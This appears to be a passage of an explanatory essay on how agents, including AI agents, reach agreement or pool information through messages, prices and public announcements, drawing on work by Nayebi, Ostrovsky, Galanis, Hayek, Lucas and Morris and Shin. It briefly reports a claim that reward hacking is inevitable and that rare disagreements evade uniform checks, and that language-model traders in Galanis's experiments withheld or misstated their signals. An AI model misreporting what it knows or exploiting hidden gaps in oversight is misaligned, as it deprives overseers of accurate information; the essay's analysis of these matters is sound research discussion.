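Suppose a server fault is equally likely to be in part 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a restart fixes only faults in parts 1 and 4. Agent 1 can tell whether the fault is in parts 1–2 or in parts 3–4. Agent 2 can tell only whether it is in part 4. The fault is in part 1.

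1. Agent 1 says that a restart has a 50 percent chance of working. It would say this wherever the fault was, so agent 2 learns nothing.
2. Agent 2 says 33 percent, which tells agent 1 that the fault isn't in part 4.
3. Agent 1 says 50 percent again. If it had seen a fault in parts 3–4, it would now know that the fault was in part 3 and say 0. Agent 2 can therefore rule out part 3.
4. Agent 2 says 50 percent, and they agree.

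Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 how quickly two such agents can reach approximate agreement. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the bound as about 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ and ε are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. The bound does not depend on the number of places where the fault could be.

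People and AI systems rarely start from the same beliefs. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption that they do and considers N agents that have to agree on M tasks, each with its own objective and up to D possible states of the world. The distance between the agents' initial beliefs is ν, which is 0 if those beliefs are the same.

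Suppose two people and three AI systems have to agree on ten objectives, and the situation depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, so D is 2²⁰, or about a million. Let ε and δ be 0.1 and ν be 0.5. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are:

| Bound | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum for any procedure | MN² log(1/ε) bits | 830 |
| Minimum for a restricted class of procedures | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 131 million |
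| Enough for Nayebi's procedure | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 780 billion |

In the restricted class, each bit can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct shared beliefs in a particular way. Nayebi says the upper and lower bounds for this class closely match apart from a polynomial term, but in this example that term accounts for nearly all of the 780 billion messages. The number of states matters more than this term only when D exceeds about three billion. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the minimum by 4 and the 780 billion by about 128.

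Copies of one AI model might start with nearly the same beliefs, which would make ν close to 0 and remove the D term from the restricted minimum. This is an inference, and it requires that the copies also update their beliefs as the theorem assumes.

### What "alignment" means in this model

Nayebi calls agents aligned when their estimates of every objective are close. The objectives are functions specified in advance, and the agents disagree because they have different beliefs about the situation. The theorem is therefore about local knowledge and beliefs, not information about goals. Nayebi nevertheless concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives. This conclusion requires the further assumption that disagreements about values work like different beliefs about a shared function.

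A critic could also object that agreement is not enough for alignment, since an AI system could estimate helpfulness exactly as people do and still pursue something else. The critic could add that agreement is not always necessary, since the 3,000 agents at the computing centre agreed only on the price and still divided the hours correctly. Nayebi partly answers this second objection by noting that the objective can be whether an action is the best one, in which case the agents need to agree only on what to do.

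Real agents aren't perfectly rational, but Nayebi argues that this strengthens the result, because anything that is hard for ideal agents will be at least as hard for real ones. That is a good argument when the agents need to agree. But the lower bounds show only that some objectives and beliefs require this much communication. Typical ones may need less, and the minimum of 131 million bits applies only to procedures in the restricted class.

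Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" goes further than the theorem behind it. If two agents' beliefs differ only about events with a probability of one in a million, and the agents learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, they need about a million samples to notice the difference. This result shows that a rare but dangerous disagreement can stay hidden, but not that an agent will exploit it. The result does support Nayebi's advice to concentrate checks on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly.

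### Steering a population with payments

An overseer can sometimes guide a very large population without agreement and without knowing how the agents' world works. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies a planner that pays agents on top of the rewards they already get. In a mean-field game (MFG), there are so many interchangeable agents that each is affected only by how the whole population behaves.

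Suppose the planner wants 60 percent of drivers on route A and 40 percent on route B, but 80 percent are on A. In the simplest version of the method, the planner pays for each route according to how far its share falls short of the target. Route A is 0.2 above its target and B is 0.2 below, so the payments start at -0.2 and 0.2. The planner adds 0.2 to both so that neither is negative, which gives 0 for A and 0.4 for B. As drivers move to B, its payment shrinks, reaching 0 at the target. The planner announces the same rule to everyone, and neither the rule nor its guarantees depend on the number of drivers. But the guarantees limit the average payment per driver, so the total payment still grows with the population.

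The problem is harder when the planner doesn't know which patterns of behaviour are possible. It has to pay agents to explore, then learn from what they do and revise its target. Widmer and colleagues proved that if the agents have no rewards of their own, both the average shortfall from the best outcome and the average payment shrink towards zero. With a standard learning method, they shrink at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bounds on them takes about 16 times as many rounds.

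If the agents already prefer some actions, the planner has to keep paying to offset those preferences. The theorem then guarantees only that the average payment approaches the payment under a simple scheme that makes every action equally attractive. Widmer and colleagues note that cheaper schemes may exist.

The planner also has to see how the whole population is distributed in every round and the record of one randomly chosen agent. The crowd can affect agents' rewards but not how they move from one situation to another, so a traffic jam could make a trip less pleasant but couldn't delay a driver's arrival. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) considers a player that can't pay anyone and steers learners only through its own moves, but this player has to know the game.

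Widmer and colleagues assume that, over any long stretch of rounds, each agent does nearly as well on average as it would have done with the best fixed behaviour. Simple learning algorithms have this property. Language-model agents may not have it. Those in the bidding experiment described earlier behaved erratically when they saw only the sum of the bids.

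## What can agents learn from seeing only an aggregate?

Each agent could act on the price of 4 for computing time without knowing what the others needed. But agents sometimes need one another's facts. If three agents have each inspected one part of a system, none of them can tell from its own part whether the whole is safe to release. An overseer who can't pass on every report may publish one number that summarises them, such as a price or the average of the agents' estimates. Whether the agents can work out the answer from that number depends on how the answer combines their separate facts.

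Suppose two agents each hold one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and trade an asset that pays 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Whichever bit an agent holds, the other agent's bit has a one-half probability of being different, so both value the asset at 0.5, and the price is 0.5. Since the price would be the same in every case, neither agent learns anything from it, and it never moves. Yet together the agents know what the asset is worth, and if either shared its single bit, the other would know the answer. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to show how a market can fail to find an answer that its traders jointly have.

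Suppose three agents hold one bit each, and the asset pays 1 if at least two of the bits are 1. An agent holding a 1 estimates 0.75, because the asset pays if at least one of the other two bits is 1. An agent holding a 0 estimates 0.25, because both of the other bits must be 1. The overseer publishes the average estimate, the agents revise their estimates, and the overseer publishes the new average.

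| Number of 1s | First average | Second average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first average differs for each number of 1s, so every agent can work out the count from it. The second average is therefore correct. If the asset instead paid when the number of 1s was odd, all three agents would estimate 0.5 forever.

### Agreement without the answer

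The two agents with the price of 0.5 agree, but on an estimate that leaves out most of what they know. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how agents reach the agreement that Aumann's theorem guarantees once they know each other's estimates. If two agents start from the same beliefs and each can observe only finitely many things, they always reach agreement by telling each other their estimates and revising them. But the estimate they agree on can differ from the one they would reach by telling each other what they had observed. The two agents with the server fault did reach that estimate, but the two agents with one bit each don't.

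Agents can also repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the agents have finished learning because their estimates have stopped changing.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that the gap is rare, because for almost all starting beliefs, one exchange of estimates leads to the same answer as pooling. In the two-bit example, suppose each bit is 1 with a probability of 0.51. The average estimate is then 0.49 if both agents hold a 1, 0.51 if both hold a 0, and 0.50 if the bits differ, so it reveals the answer. But this works only if the agents read and interpret a difference of 0.01 correctly. If the overseer rounds the average to the nearest tenth, it is always 0.5, and the agents again learn nothing from it. Near failures like this are much more common than exact ones and can be just as bad in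 practice.

In a larger group, each agent may see only a summary of everyone's estimates. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page showed in 1986 that this can be enough for agreement. Suppose the agents started from the same beliefs, and they all know the summary, all know that the others know it, and so on. Their estimates must then be equal if the summary is of a suitable kind. Feigenbaum and colleagues explain that a sum of one term per agent is suitable if each term rises with that agent's estimate, as in an average.

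Agents that see only the highest of their estimates may continue to disagree. Suppose two agents each see one bit and know that at least one of the two bits is 1, with the three remaining cases equally likely. An asset pays 1 if both bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent with a 0 knows that the asset pays nothing, while an agent with a 1 estimates its value at 0.5. The highest estimate is 0.5 in every case, so the agents learn nothing from it, and an agent with a 0 still disagrees with one that has a 1. The average estimate is 0.5 if both bits are 1 and 0.25 otherwise, so agents that see the average learn whether the asset pays.

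### Which questions a price can answer

Feigenbaum and colleagues worked out when agreement is also correct. In their market, each of n agents holds one bit. In every round, each agent bids its current estimate of what the asset will pay, and the price is the average bid. The price always reaches the correct value, whatever the agents' shared starting beliefs, if the asset pays according to a weighted count of the bits:

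it pays 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here xᵢ is agent i's bit, and wᵢ is a fixed weight, which can be negative. In the three-agent example, each weight is ½. The proof shows that the price can't get stuck.

1. Suppose the price stops moving somewhere between 0 and 1. By McKelvey and Page's theorem, every agent's estimate then equals the price.
2. So, given what everyone can infer from past prices, knowing any one bit doesn't change the estimate. Each bit is therefore as likely to be 1 when the asset pays as when it doesn't.
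3. The weighted count then has the same average in both cases.
4. But the count is at least 1 whenever the asset pays and below 1 whenever it doesn't, so the two averages can't be equal.

For any other rule, some starting beliefs keep the price at 0.5 forever. In the two-bit example, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the bits match or differ, so no weights on the bits can separate the two cases.

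Even when the price reaches the correct value, it can take up to n rounds. Suppose 20 agents each hold one digit of two ten-digit binary numbers, and the asset pays if the sum has an eleventh digit. The payoff depends on a weighted count of the digits, but for some starting beliefs the agents need at least ten rounds, because each price may reveal something about only one pair of digits.

These results assume exact prices. If 1,001 agents hold one fair bit each and the asset pays when most of the bits are 1, each additional 1 raises the first price by only about 0.000025. A price in whole cents would practically always be 0.50, and the agents would learn almost nothing from it.

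An overseer can sometimes solve the problem by asking a different question. Suppose two agents trade an asset that pays when both bits are 1, and the price is their average estimate. The price is 0.5 if both bits are 1, 0.25 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The agents can therefore infer from a price of 0.25 that their bits differ, which they could not learn from the asset designed to track whether the bits differ. With one asset for every possible combination of bits, agents could recover all the bits, but 30 bits would require more than a billion assets.

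### When agents trade for profit

So far, the agents have bid honestly. An agent that trades for profit might hide what it knows, or trade in the wrong direction at first to mislead the others. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) studied when the price still becomes correct. In his model, the agents' combined knowledge is enough to determine what the asset is worth, but no single agent has to know its value.

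The answer depends on whether the asset is separable. An asset is *non-separable* if there are starting beliefs and a number v that meet two conditions:

- in every situation that the beliefs allow, each agent estimates the asset's value at exactly v;
- in at least one of those situations, the asset is not worth v.

Otherwise it is separable. The two-bit asset is non-separable, because fair bits and v = 0.5 meet both conditions.

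Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable asset approaches its true value towards the end of trading in every equilibrium, whatever starting beliefs the agents share. The argument is that the beliefs of an observer who watches only the prices must eventually settle. If they settle while the asset could still have different values, separability means there is a chance that some agent has a better estimate than the current price. That agent could profit by correcting the price in any late round, so in equilibrium it can't leave the price uncorrected forever. If an asset isn't separable, the price stays wrong in some equilibrium for some starting beliefs.

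A voting test shows whether an asset is separable. For each v, we try to give every possible observation by every agent a number of votes, so that the total is positive whenever the asset is worth more than v and negative whenever it is worth less. For the two-bit asset and v = 0.5, let s₀ and s₁ be agent 1's votes when it holds 0 or 1, and let t₀ and t₁ be agent 2's. The votes must satisfy

s₁ + t₀ > 0 and s₀ + t₁ > 0

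s₁ + t₁ < 0 and s₀ + t₀ < 0.

Adding up either line gives the sum of all four votes, which can't be both positive and negative. This is also why it was impossible to reward an agent for pressing different colours in two rooms.

Many useful assets are separable, including any whose value rises with the sum of the agents' signals, any whose value equals their lowest, highest or median signal, and any that pays in exactly one combination of circumstances.

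Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that the guarantee can fail for separable assets when some agents have imprecise beliefs and avoid options whose odds they don't know. The starting price, which carries no information, can then affect the final one. They also found this in an experiment with prediction markets, where people trade assets whose payoff depends on the answer to a question.

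### Why find anything out?

All these agents had their information from the start. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if agents must spend effort or money to get information, prices can't reveal all of it. If they did, an agent that gathered information would know no more than one that only read the price, so nobody would gather any, and there would be none for the price to reveal. In their model, prices stay partly informative because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. These trades also affect the price, so others can't infer from it everything the informed agents know, and the informed agents can profit from their information.

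*Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (Kuhle, 2024) restates a model of this kind, which shows how quickly the motive disappears. Suppose a great many traders each observe an asset's value with an error of variance 1 and have a risk aversion of 1. The table shows one trader's remaining uncertainty about the value, measured as a variance.

| Standard deviation of the unrelated trades | Trader sees only the price | Trader also makes its own observation |
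| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A trader that makes its own observation halves its uncertainty when unrelated trades add a lot of noise to the price, but reduces it by only 1 percent when they add a little. In the second case, even a small cost would outweigh the benefit of observing.

*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) found that letting agents buy more information during trading can also help. It notes that a small change in what agents privately know can make a separable asset non-separable. But as information becomes cheaper, nearly all assets end up at the right price, whatever the agents knew at first. In the two-bit example, when the price is stuck at 0.5, an agent could pay to see the other agent's bit and profit by correcting the price.

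An overseer of AI agents can more simply assign investigations and reward them separately, so that finding things out doesn't depend on trading profits. This is an inference, and it works only if the overseer can check whether the agents investigated. The overseer may also learn more by reading what agents write than by watching what they trade. In Kuhle's model, a chatbot that sees traders' questions estimates the asset's value better than the market does, because unrelated trades don't add noise to the questions.

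### Agents that take a price at face value

The theorems also require each agent to infer from the price what the others know. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 1997) calculates the price when agents trade only on their own beliefs. If they are all equally cautious, the odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the agents' odds. More cautious agents influence the price less because they trade less.

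Such a price summarises opinions without combining the evidence behind them. Suppose two agents each start at 50 percent that a repair will work, and each finds independent evidence that raises its estimate to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The price is 0.80, but the two pieces of evidence together imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. An overseer who assumes the price reflects everything the agents know would be too pessimistic about the repair.

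### Three language models in a market

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests whether language models can make the inferences that the theorems require. In each market, three agents traded an asset that paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded a target and 0 otherwise. Three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, determined the payoff. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. The agents knew how the signals determined the payoff and who saw which signals, but none of them saw all three. They traded in a fixed order with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and changes the price after each trade. To maximize its expected profit from the current trade, an agent should move the price to its own estimate of the probability that the asset will pay 1. The prompt listed how various trades would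 move the price so that the agents didn't have to do difficult arithmetic.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty, with twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Level | Each agent knows | The asset pays if | Actual signals | Ideal prices after each trade | Median probability on the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
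| Easy | Its own signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Its own signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | Its own signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The asset is separable at every level, so in theory the price should become correct at all four. Perfect reasoners who considered only their current trade would reach the correct price after each had traded once. The models' median result was nearly perfect at two levels, but no better than a coin toss at the hardest.

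The medium level is a weaker test than it looks, because agent 3 holds a "no", which settles the answer by itself. It can therefore set the right price without learning anything from the others. At the easy level, agent 2 must infer agent 1's signal from the price. Galanis also used only one combination of signals per level, so the results partly reflect those particular cases. Weaker teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 at both the hard and very hard levels, although the asset was worth 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Some of their apparent success at the hard level was therefore probably luck.

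At the very hard level, agent 3 has to learn from a price that doesn't move.

1. Agent 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both yes. The asset pays only if signal 1 is no, so agent 1 sets the price at 0.5. If signals 2 and 3 had both been no, the price would have been 0, so everyone can rule that out.
2. Agent 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are both yes and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been no, agent 2 would have known that signal 2 was yes, and then it would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1.
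3. Agent 3 can therefore conclude that signal 3 is yes. It already knows that the other two are yes, so all three are, and the asset is worth 0.

This is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people try to work out the colour of their own hats. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market. People also struggle with this kind of reasoning, and in similar experiments most manage no more than two steps.

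In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the true value.

| Level | Four most capable teams in January | Teams in April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better at every level except the hardest, where they mainly became more cautious. Across all the January teams, 30.3 percent of the very hard markets ended more than 0.9 away from the truth, and 37.6 percent ended close to 0.5. In April, these shares were 10.4 and 66.0 percent. A price near 0.5 is less dangerous than a confident mistake, but an overseer can't tell from it whether the agents lack the facts or have failed to combine them. Galanis tested no newer models, so the best ones may no longer fail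 at the hardest level.

Free communication didn't help either. Galanis let the agents post public comments in some of the markets, and accuracy was about the same with or without comments, even though the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect. Theory predicted that comments wouldn't help, but only because the price was supposed to reveal everything already. At the harder levels it didn't, and comments could have supplied the missing information. At the very hard level, for example, agent 3 lacked a single bit, which either of the other agents could have told it.

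The agents had a reason to keep quiet, since each was trading for its own profit. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes, and they withheld or misstated their signals more often at the three harder levels than at the easy one. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because at their last trades, when honesty would not have reduced their profits, the first two agents were no more open than before. In 1,728 further markets, Galanis told the agents the results of the first ones, including that comments didn't affect accuracy. The agents revealed even less, and the prices were no more accurate.

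Prices could still direct AI agents despite these failures. An agent that buys computing time only has to compare the price with what an hour is worth to it, whereas these agents had to work out what others knew. These agents also saw every earlier trade and knew how the signals were distributed, so agents that see only the current price would have less information.

An overseer that needs agents to combine their facts may do better to have them report those facts and to remove their reason to hide them. In Galanis's markets, the agents' total profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the true value. If an overseer paid each agent according to this total instead of its own trades, no agent would gain by misleading another. Galanis didn't test this, so that it would work is an inference, which assumes that agents respond to the shared reward.

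## What goes wrong when agents know the signal but not its cause?

Unlike the language models in Galanis's markets, nobody in Hayek's best-known example has to work out other agents' facts from a price. Tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has been lost. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less. The few people who know of the new demand move resources to it, and others fill the gap this leaves. The effect then spreads to tin's substitutes and the substitutes of those substitutes.

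The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How much tin a user should buy depends only on what tin costs compared with the alternatives.
2. Today's price measures that cost correctly.
3. The user can change its choice whenever the price changes, so today it needs to consider only today's cost.
4. Therefore two causes that lead to the same price call for the same choice, and a user loses nothing by not knowing which one is at work.

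All three premises hold for a factory that can make this week's cans from either tin or aluminium and switch back next week for free. The second premise fails if a government holds the price of tin down during a shortage, because users then have no reason to use less of it. Hayek conceded that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

The third premise fails whenever a choice is hard to reverse. Hayek may not have meant the argument to cover such choices, since the passage is about a person's "immediate decision" and what is scarce "at the particular moment". But many responses to scarcity are investments, and their value depends on how long the scarcity lasts.

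### A brief shortage or a lasting one

Suppose a factory uses 10 tons of tin a year and will run for another ten years. The price of tin has just risen from 20,000 to 30,000 dollars a ton. For 250,000 dollars, the factory can convert its machines to a substitute that costs what tin used to cost. Converting saves 100,000 dollars a year for as long as tin stays expensive. The high price will last if the cause is a new use for tin, but it will fall back after a year if the cause is a flooded mine. The table shows the factory's gain compared with never converting, in thousands of dollars and ignoring interest.

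| Plan | New use for tin | Flooded mine | Average if both are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert now | 750 | −150 | 300 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 650 | 0 | 325 |
| Learn the cause, then decide | 750 | 0 | 375 |

The price is 30,000 dollars in both cases, so the factory can't use it to choose. Without knowing the cause, the factory does best by waiting, which gains it 325,000 dollars on average. A one-bit message naming the cause adds another 50,000 dollars.

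*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule that explains why waiting is sensible here. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if delay costs more than the expected regret, which is the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake times the size of that mistake. Waiting a year costs the factory $100,000 if the high price lasts, or $50,000 on average. Converting now has a 50 percent chance of being a $150,000 mistake, so the expected regret is $75,000. The factory should convert at once only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the high price will last.

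The rule also depends on the factory eventually learning how long the high price will last. If it could never find out, it would gain nothing by waiting and should convert now. Bernanke applied the rule to a country that imports energy and doesn't know how long a new cartel of exporters will survive. The country's firms can invest in equipment that saves energy or equipment that uses a lot of it. Investment can collapse while they wait to learn which kind they need, even though investing looks better in every period than holding on to the resources.

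A defender of Hayek could answer that the price of tin for later delivery can replace the message about the cause, but this works only if some traders know more than the factory does. If the factory can buy tin for delivery in two years at 20,000 dollars a ton, traders evidently expect the shortage to be over by then. If traders also think both causes equally likely, that tin will cost about 25,000 dollars, and the factory will learn nothing new.

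In the oil market, the cause of a price rise helps predict how long it will last. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, estimated the effects of three causes between 1975 and 2007. Fear of future shortages raised the price immediately, substantially and persistently. A worldwide boom in demand for industrial commodities also raised it substantially and for a long time, but after some delay. Disruptions of oil production raised it only slightly and briefly. The estimate for fear is less certain because Kilian couldn't observe fear directly. The study measured world demand from the cost of shipping dry cargo and attributed to fear most of the price changes that neither demand nor production could explain.

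Hellwig and Venkateswaran (2024), in *Dispersed Information, Nominal Rigidities and Monetary Business Cycles*, turned Hayek's argument into a theorem. Each firm in their model sees its own sales and the wages it pays, but not whether a change affects only itself or the whole economy. If firms can adjust immediately, they do exactly what they would do if they knew everything. If they must set prices for some time ahead, this is still true only under two conditions:

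- changes that affect one firm last as long as changes that affect the whole economy;
- no firm's best price depends on what other firms charge.

The first condition fails in the tin example. When all causes fade at the same rate, today's costs predict future costs equally well whatever the cause, so the firm doesn't need to know it.

When the conditions fail, not knowing the cause may still do little harm at first. Hellwig and Venkateswaran fitted a version of the model to data on price changes. In that version, prices responded to a change in the money supply almost as they would have with full information for the first two or three quarters, then diverged from the full-information response. The firms never learned that the money supply had changed, which probably makes the divergence larger than it would be in practice.

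### One price with two causes

A firm in that model sees both what it sells and what it pays for labour. The economist Robert Lucas studied suppliers that see only the price of their own product. When that price rises, a supplier should produce more if the cause is higher demand for its product, but change nothing if all prices have risen together, because its earnings then buy no more than before.

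Lucas developed the idea in 1972 and tested a simple version the following year. In that version, which Lucas (1973) presents in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, the supplier knows how much each kind of change usually varies. Let τ² be the variance of local price changes and σ² the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. When its price is higher than expected, the supplier's best guess is that the local part of the surprise is the fraction

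θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ² is 1 and σ² is 3, θ is one quarter. A supplier whose price is 4 percent higher than expected therefore acts as if demand for its own product had raised the price by 1 percent.

| Actual cause of the 4 percent rise | Local rise it should respond to | Local rise it responds to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher demand for this product | 4% | 1% |
| A rise in all prices | 0% | 1% |

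The supplier is wrong in both cases, though its reasoning is sound. Its guess about the local change has an average squared error of 0.75. The error would be 1 if it ignored the price and 3 if it treated the whole surprise as local. No other way of reading the single price gives a smaller error.

One more number, the unexpected rise in general prices, removes the supplier's error completely. If a statistics office announces that this rise was 4 percent, the supplier knows that nothing has changed for its own product. If the office announces zero, the supplier knows that the whole 4 percent is local. The same announcement serves every supplier in every market. Even an announcement whose own error has a variance of 1 reduces the supplier's average squared error from 0.75 to 0.43.

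The extra number doesn't have to come from an authority. Hellwig and Venkateswaran point out that Lucas's suppliers are confused because they learn from only one market. A firm that also hires workers can compare its price with the wage. If both have risen by 4 percent, it has no reason to expand, and it can work this out without learning why they rose.

Lucas's model predicts that suppliers respond less to price surprises in countries where the general price level is less stable. Lucas compared 18 countries from 1951 to 1967. An extra 1 percent of total spending raised output in the same year by about 0.9 percent in the United States, where prices were stable, but by only about 0.01 percent in Argentina, where prices were very unstable. This fits the prediction, but only Argentina and Paraguay had very unstable prices, so Lucas admitted that the sample effectively provides just two "points".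 The same pattern would appear if firms changed their prices more often when inflation is high.

If the model is right, a government that keeps raising spending to stimulate output makes prices a less reliable signal for suppliers. When σ² rises from 3 to 99, θ falls from 1/4 to 1/100. Suppliers then hardly react to price changes, including the local ones that should lead them to produce more.

### When everyone hears the same announcement

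Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found a case in which a more accurate announcement from an authority makes things worse, so an authority may sometimes do better not to announce what it knows.

In their model, a large number of agents each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close to both the truth, such as the real state of the economy, and the numbers that others choose. It puts weight r on matching others and 1 − r on matching the truth. Investors are in this position when they care about both what a share is worth and what other investors will pay for it. Each agent has a private estimate of the truth, and everyone hears the same public estimate.

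Suppose the public estimate is 4, an agent's private estimate is 10, and the two are equally accurate. An agent that cared only about the truth would choose 7. But if the truth is about 7, other agents' private estimates will average about 7, and combining these with the public 4 will give them an average of 5.5. The agent expects the others to reason the same way about everyone else, which gives 4.75, and each further step moves closer to 4. If r is ¾, the agent ends up choosing 5.2. It gives the public estimate 80 percent of the weight, although it considers the two estimates equally accurate.

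Relying on the public estimate helps an agent match the others, but in this model one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. Society benefits only when the agents are close to the truth. So the agents give the public estimate too much weight, and any error in it moves them all in the same direction.

The next table shows the result when r is ¾. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, and each private estimate has a precision of 1.

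| Precision of the public estimate | Weight agents give it | Average squared error | Error if agents cared only about the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No announcement | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A very poor announcement is worse than none, and improving it from almost worthless to a precision of 1/8 increases the error. Beyond that point, every improvement helps. Writing α for the precision of the public estimate and β for that of the private ones, Morris and Shin showed that a slightly more precise announcement does harm exactly when

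α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above ½, so the agents must care more about matching one another than about the truth.

Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to publish less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the formula supports the opposite conclusion. The right-hand side is at most 1/8, when r is ¾, so more precision can do harm only if the public estimate's error variance is more than eight times a single agent's. Svensson considered this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does. An announcement as accurate as the private estimates is also always better than none.

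Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply under the same title, accepted both conclusions but added two qualifications. One is that an announcement is better than silence only if its precision exceeds (2r − 1)β. If r is 0.95, this threshold is 90 percent of the private precision, much higher than one eighth.

The other qualification is that when agents share an error, a less accurate announcement can sometimes help them more. Suppose r is ½ and two agents' private estimates contain the same mistaken piece of conventional wisdom. A central bank has two sources, one of which also contains this mistake. Publishing the average of both sources gives an announcement with an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 if the bank uses only the independent source. Yet the agents' average squared error is 0.39 after the first announcement and 0.35 after the second, because the second doesn't contain their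 shared mistake. This result depends on how strongly the mistake affects the bank's source. Svensson preferred a case in which the effect is half as strong, and there publishing the best estimate reduces the agents' error to 0.20.

The case for silence is therefore weak when agents' errors are independent, and uncertain when they share a mistake. It also assumes that society gains nothing when agents match each other's actions. Hellwig studied firms that set prices, where differences between similar firms' prices are wasteful, and found that public announcements always help in that setting.

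Tin users may not want to match one another, because each factory that converts leaves more tin for the rest and makes conversion less worthwhile for them. Morris and Shin found that agents who benefit from differing make the reverse mistake and rely too heavily on their private information.

### What a cause adds and what it costs

Bowles, Kirman and Sethi (2017), in *Retrospectives*, distinguish Hayek's description of the market as a system that processes information from his advocacy of largely unregulated markets, which he thought superior because of how they use knowledge. The tin argument supports the description well, at least for choices that people can easily reverse. It gives much less reason to rely on prices alone, since a public statement can supply what a price leaves out.

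Such a statement is worth making only if agents would act differently under different causes of the same price. Knowing why tin is expensive is worth 50,000 dollars for the conversion but nothing for this week's cans. Even for the conversion, telling the factory "the price will stay high for ten years" would work just as well as telling it the cause. Lucas's suppliers could likewise be told just the general price level. If the sender knows which decision the agents face, it can work out the consequence of the cause and send only that.

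Knowing the cause becomes more useful when agents face many different decisions. When oil prices rise, one firm may need to know how long they will stay high, and another whether its customers are about to buy less. Kilian attributes the rise after 2003 mainly to a worldwide boom, and argues that this is why no major US recession had followed. A firm that knew about the boom could have expected both expensive fuel and strong sales. Both firms could answer their questions from the short message "a worldwide boom", but only if they knew enough economics.

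A sender can also get the cause wrong, and then everyone who hears the message makes the same mistake. Suppose an official cares only about the average of 100 agents' choices, and the public estimate is as accurate as each private one. If the private errors are independent, they largely cancel in the average, but the public error doesn't. A calculation by Morris and Shin implies that the agents should give the public estimate only about 1 percent of the weight. Morris and Shin add that agents who rely on announcements have less reason to gather their own information.

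The overseer can avoid some of these mistakes by waiting to share the cause until it is certain, but agents then have to act for longer without knowing it. According to Morris and Shin, Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

Explaining the cause also can't replace the price. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond to it. A factory that hears about the flooded mine but still pays 20,000 dollars a ton knows why tin is scarce, but has no new financial reason to use less of it.

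## Do AI systems act better when they are told the reasons?

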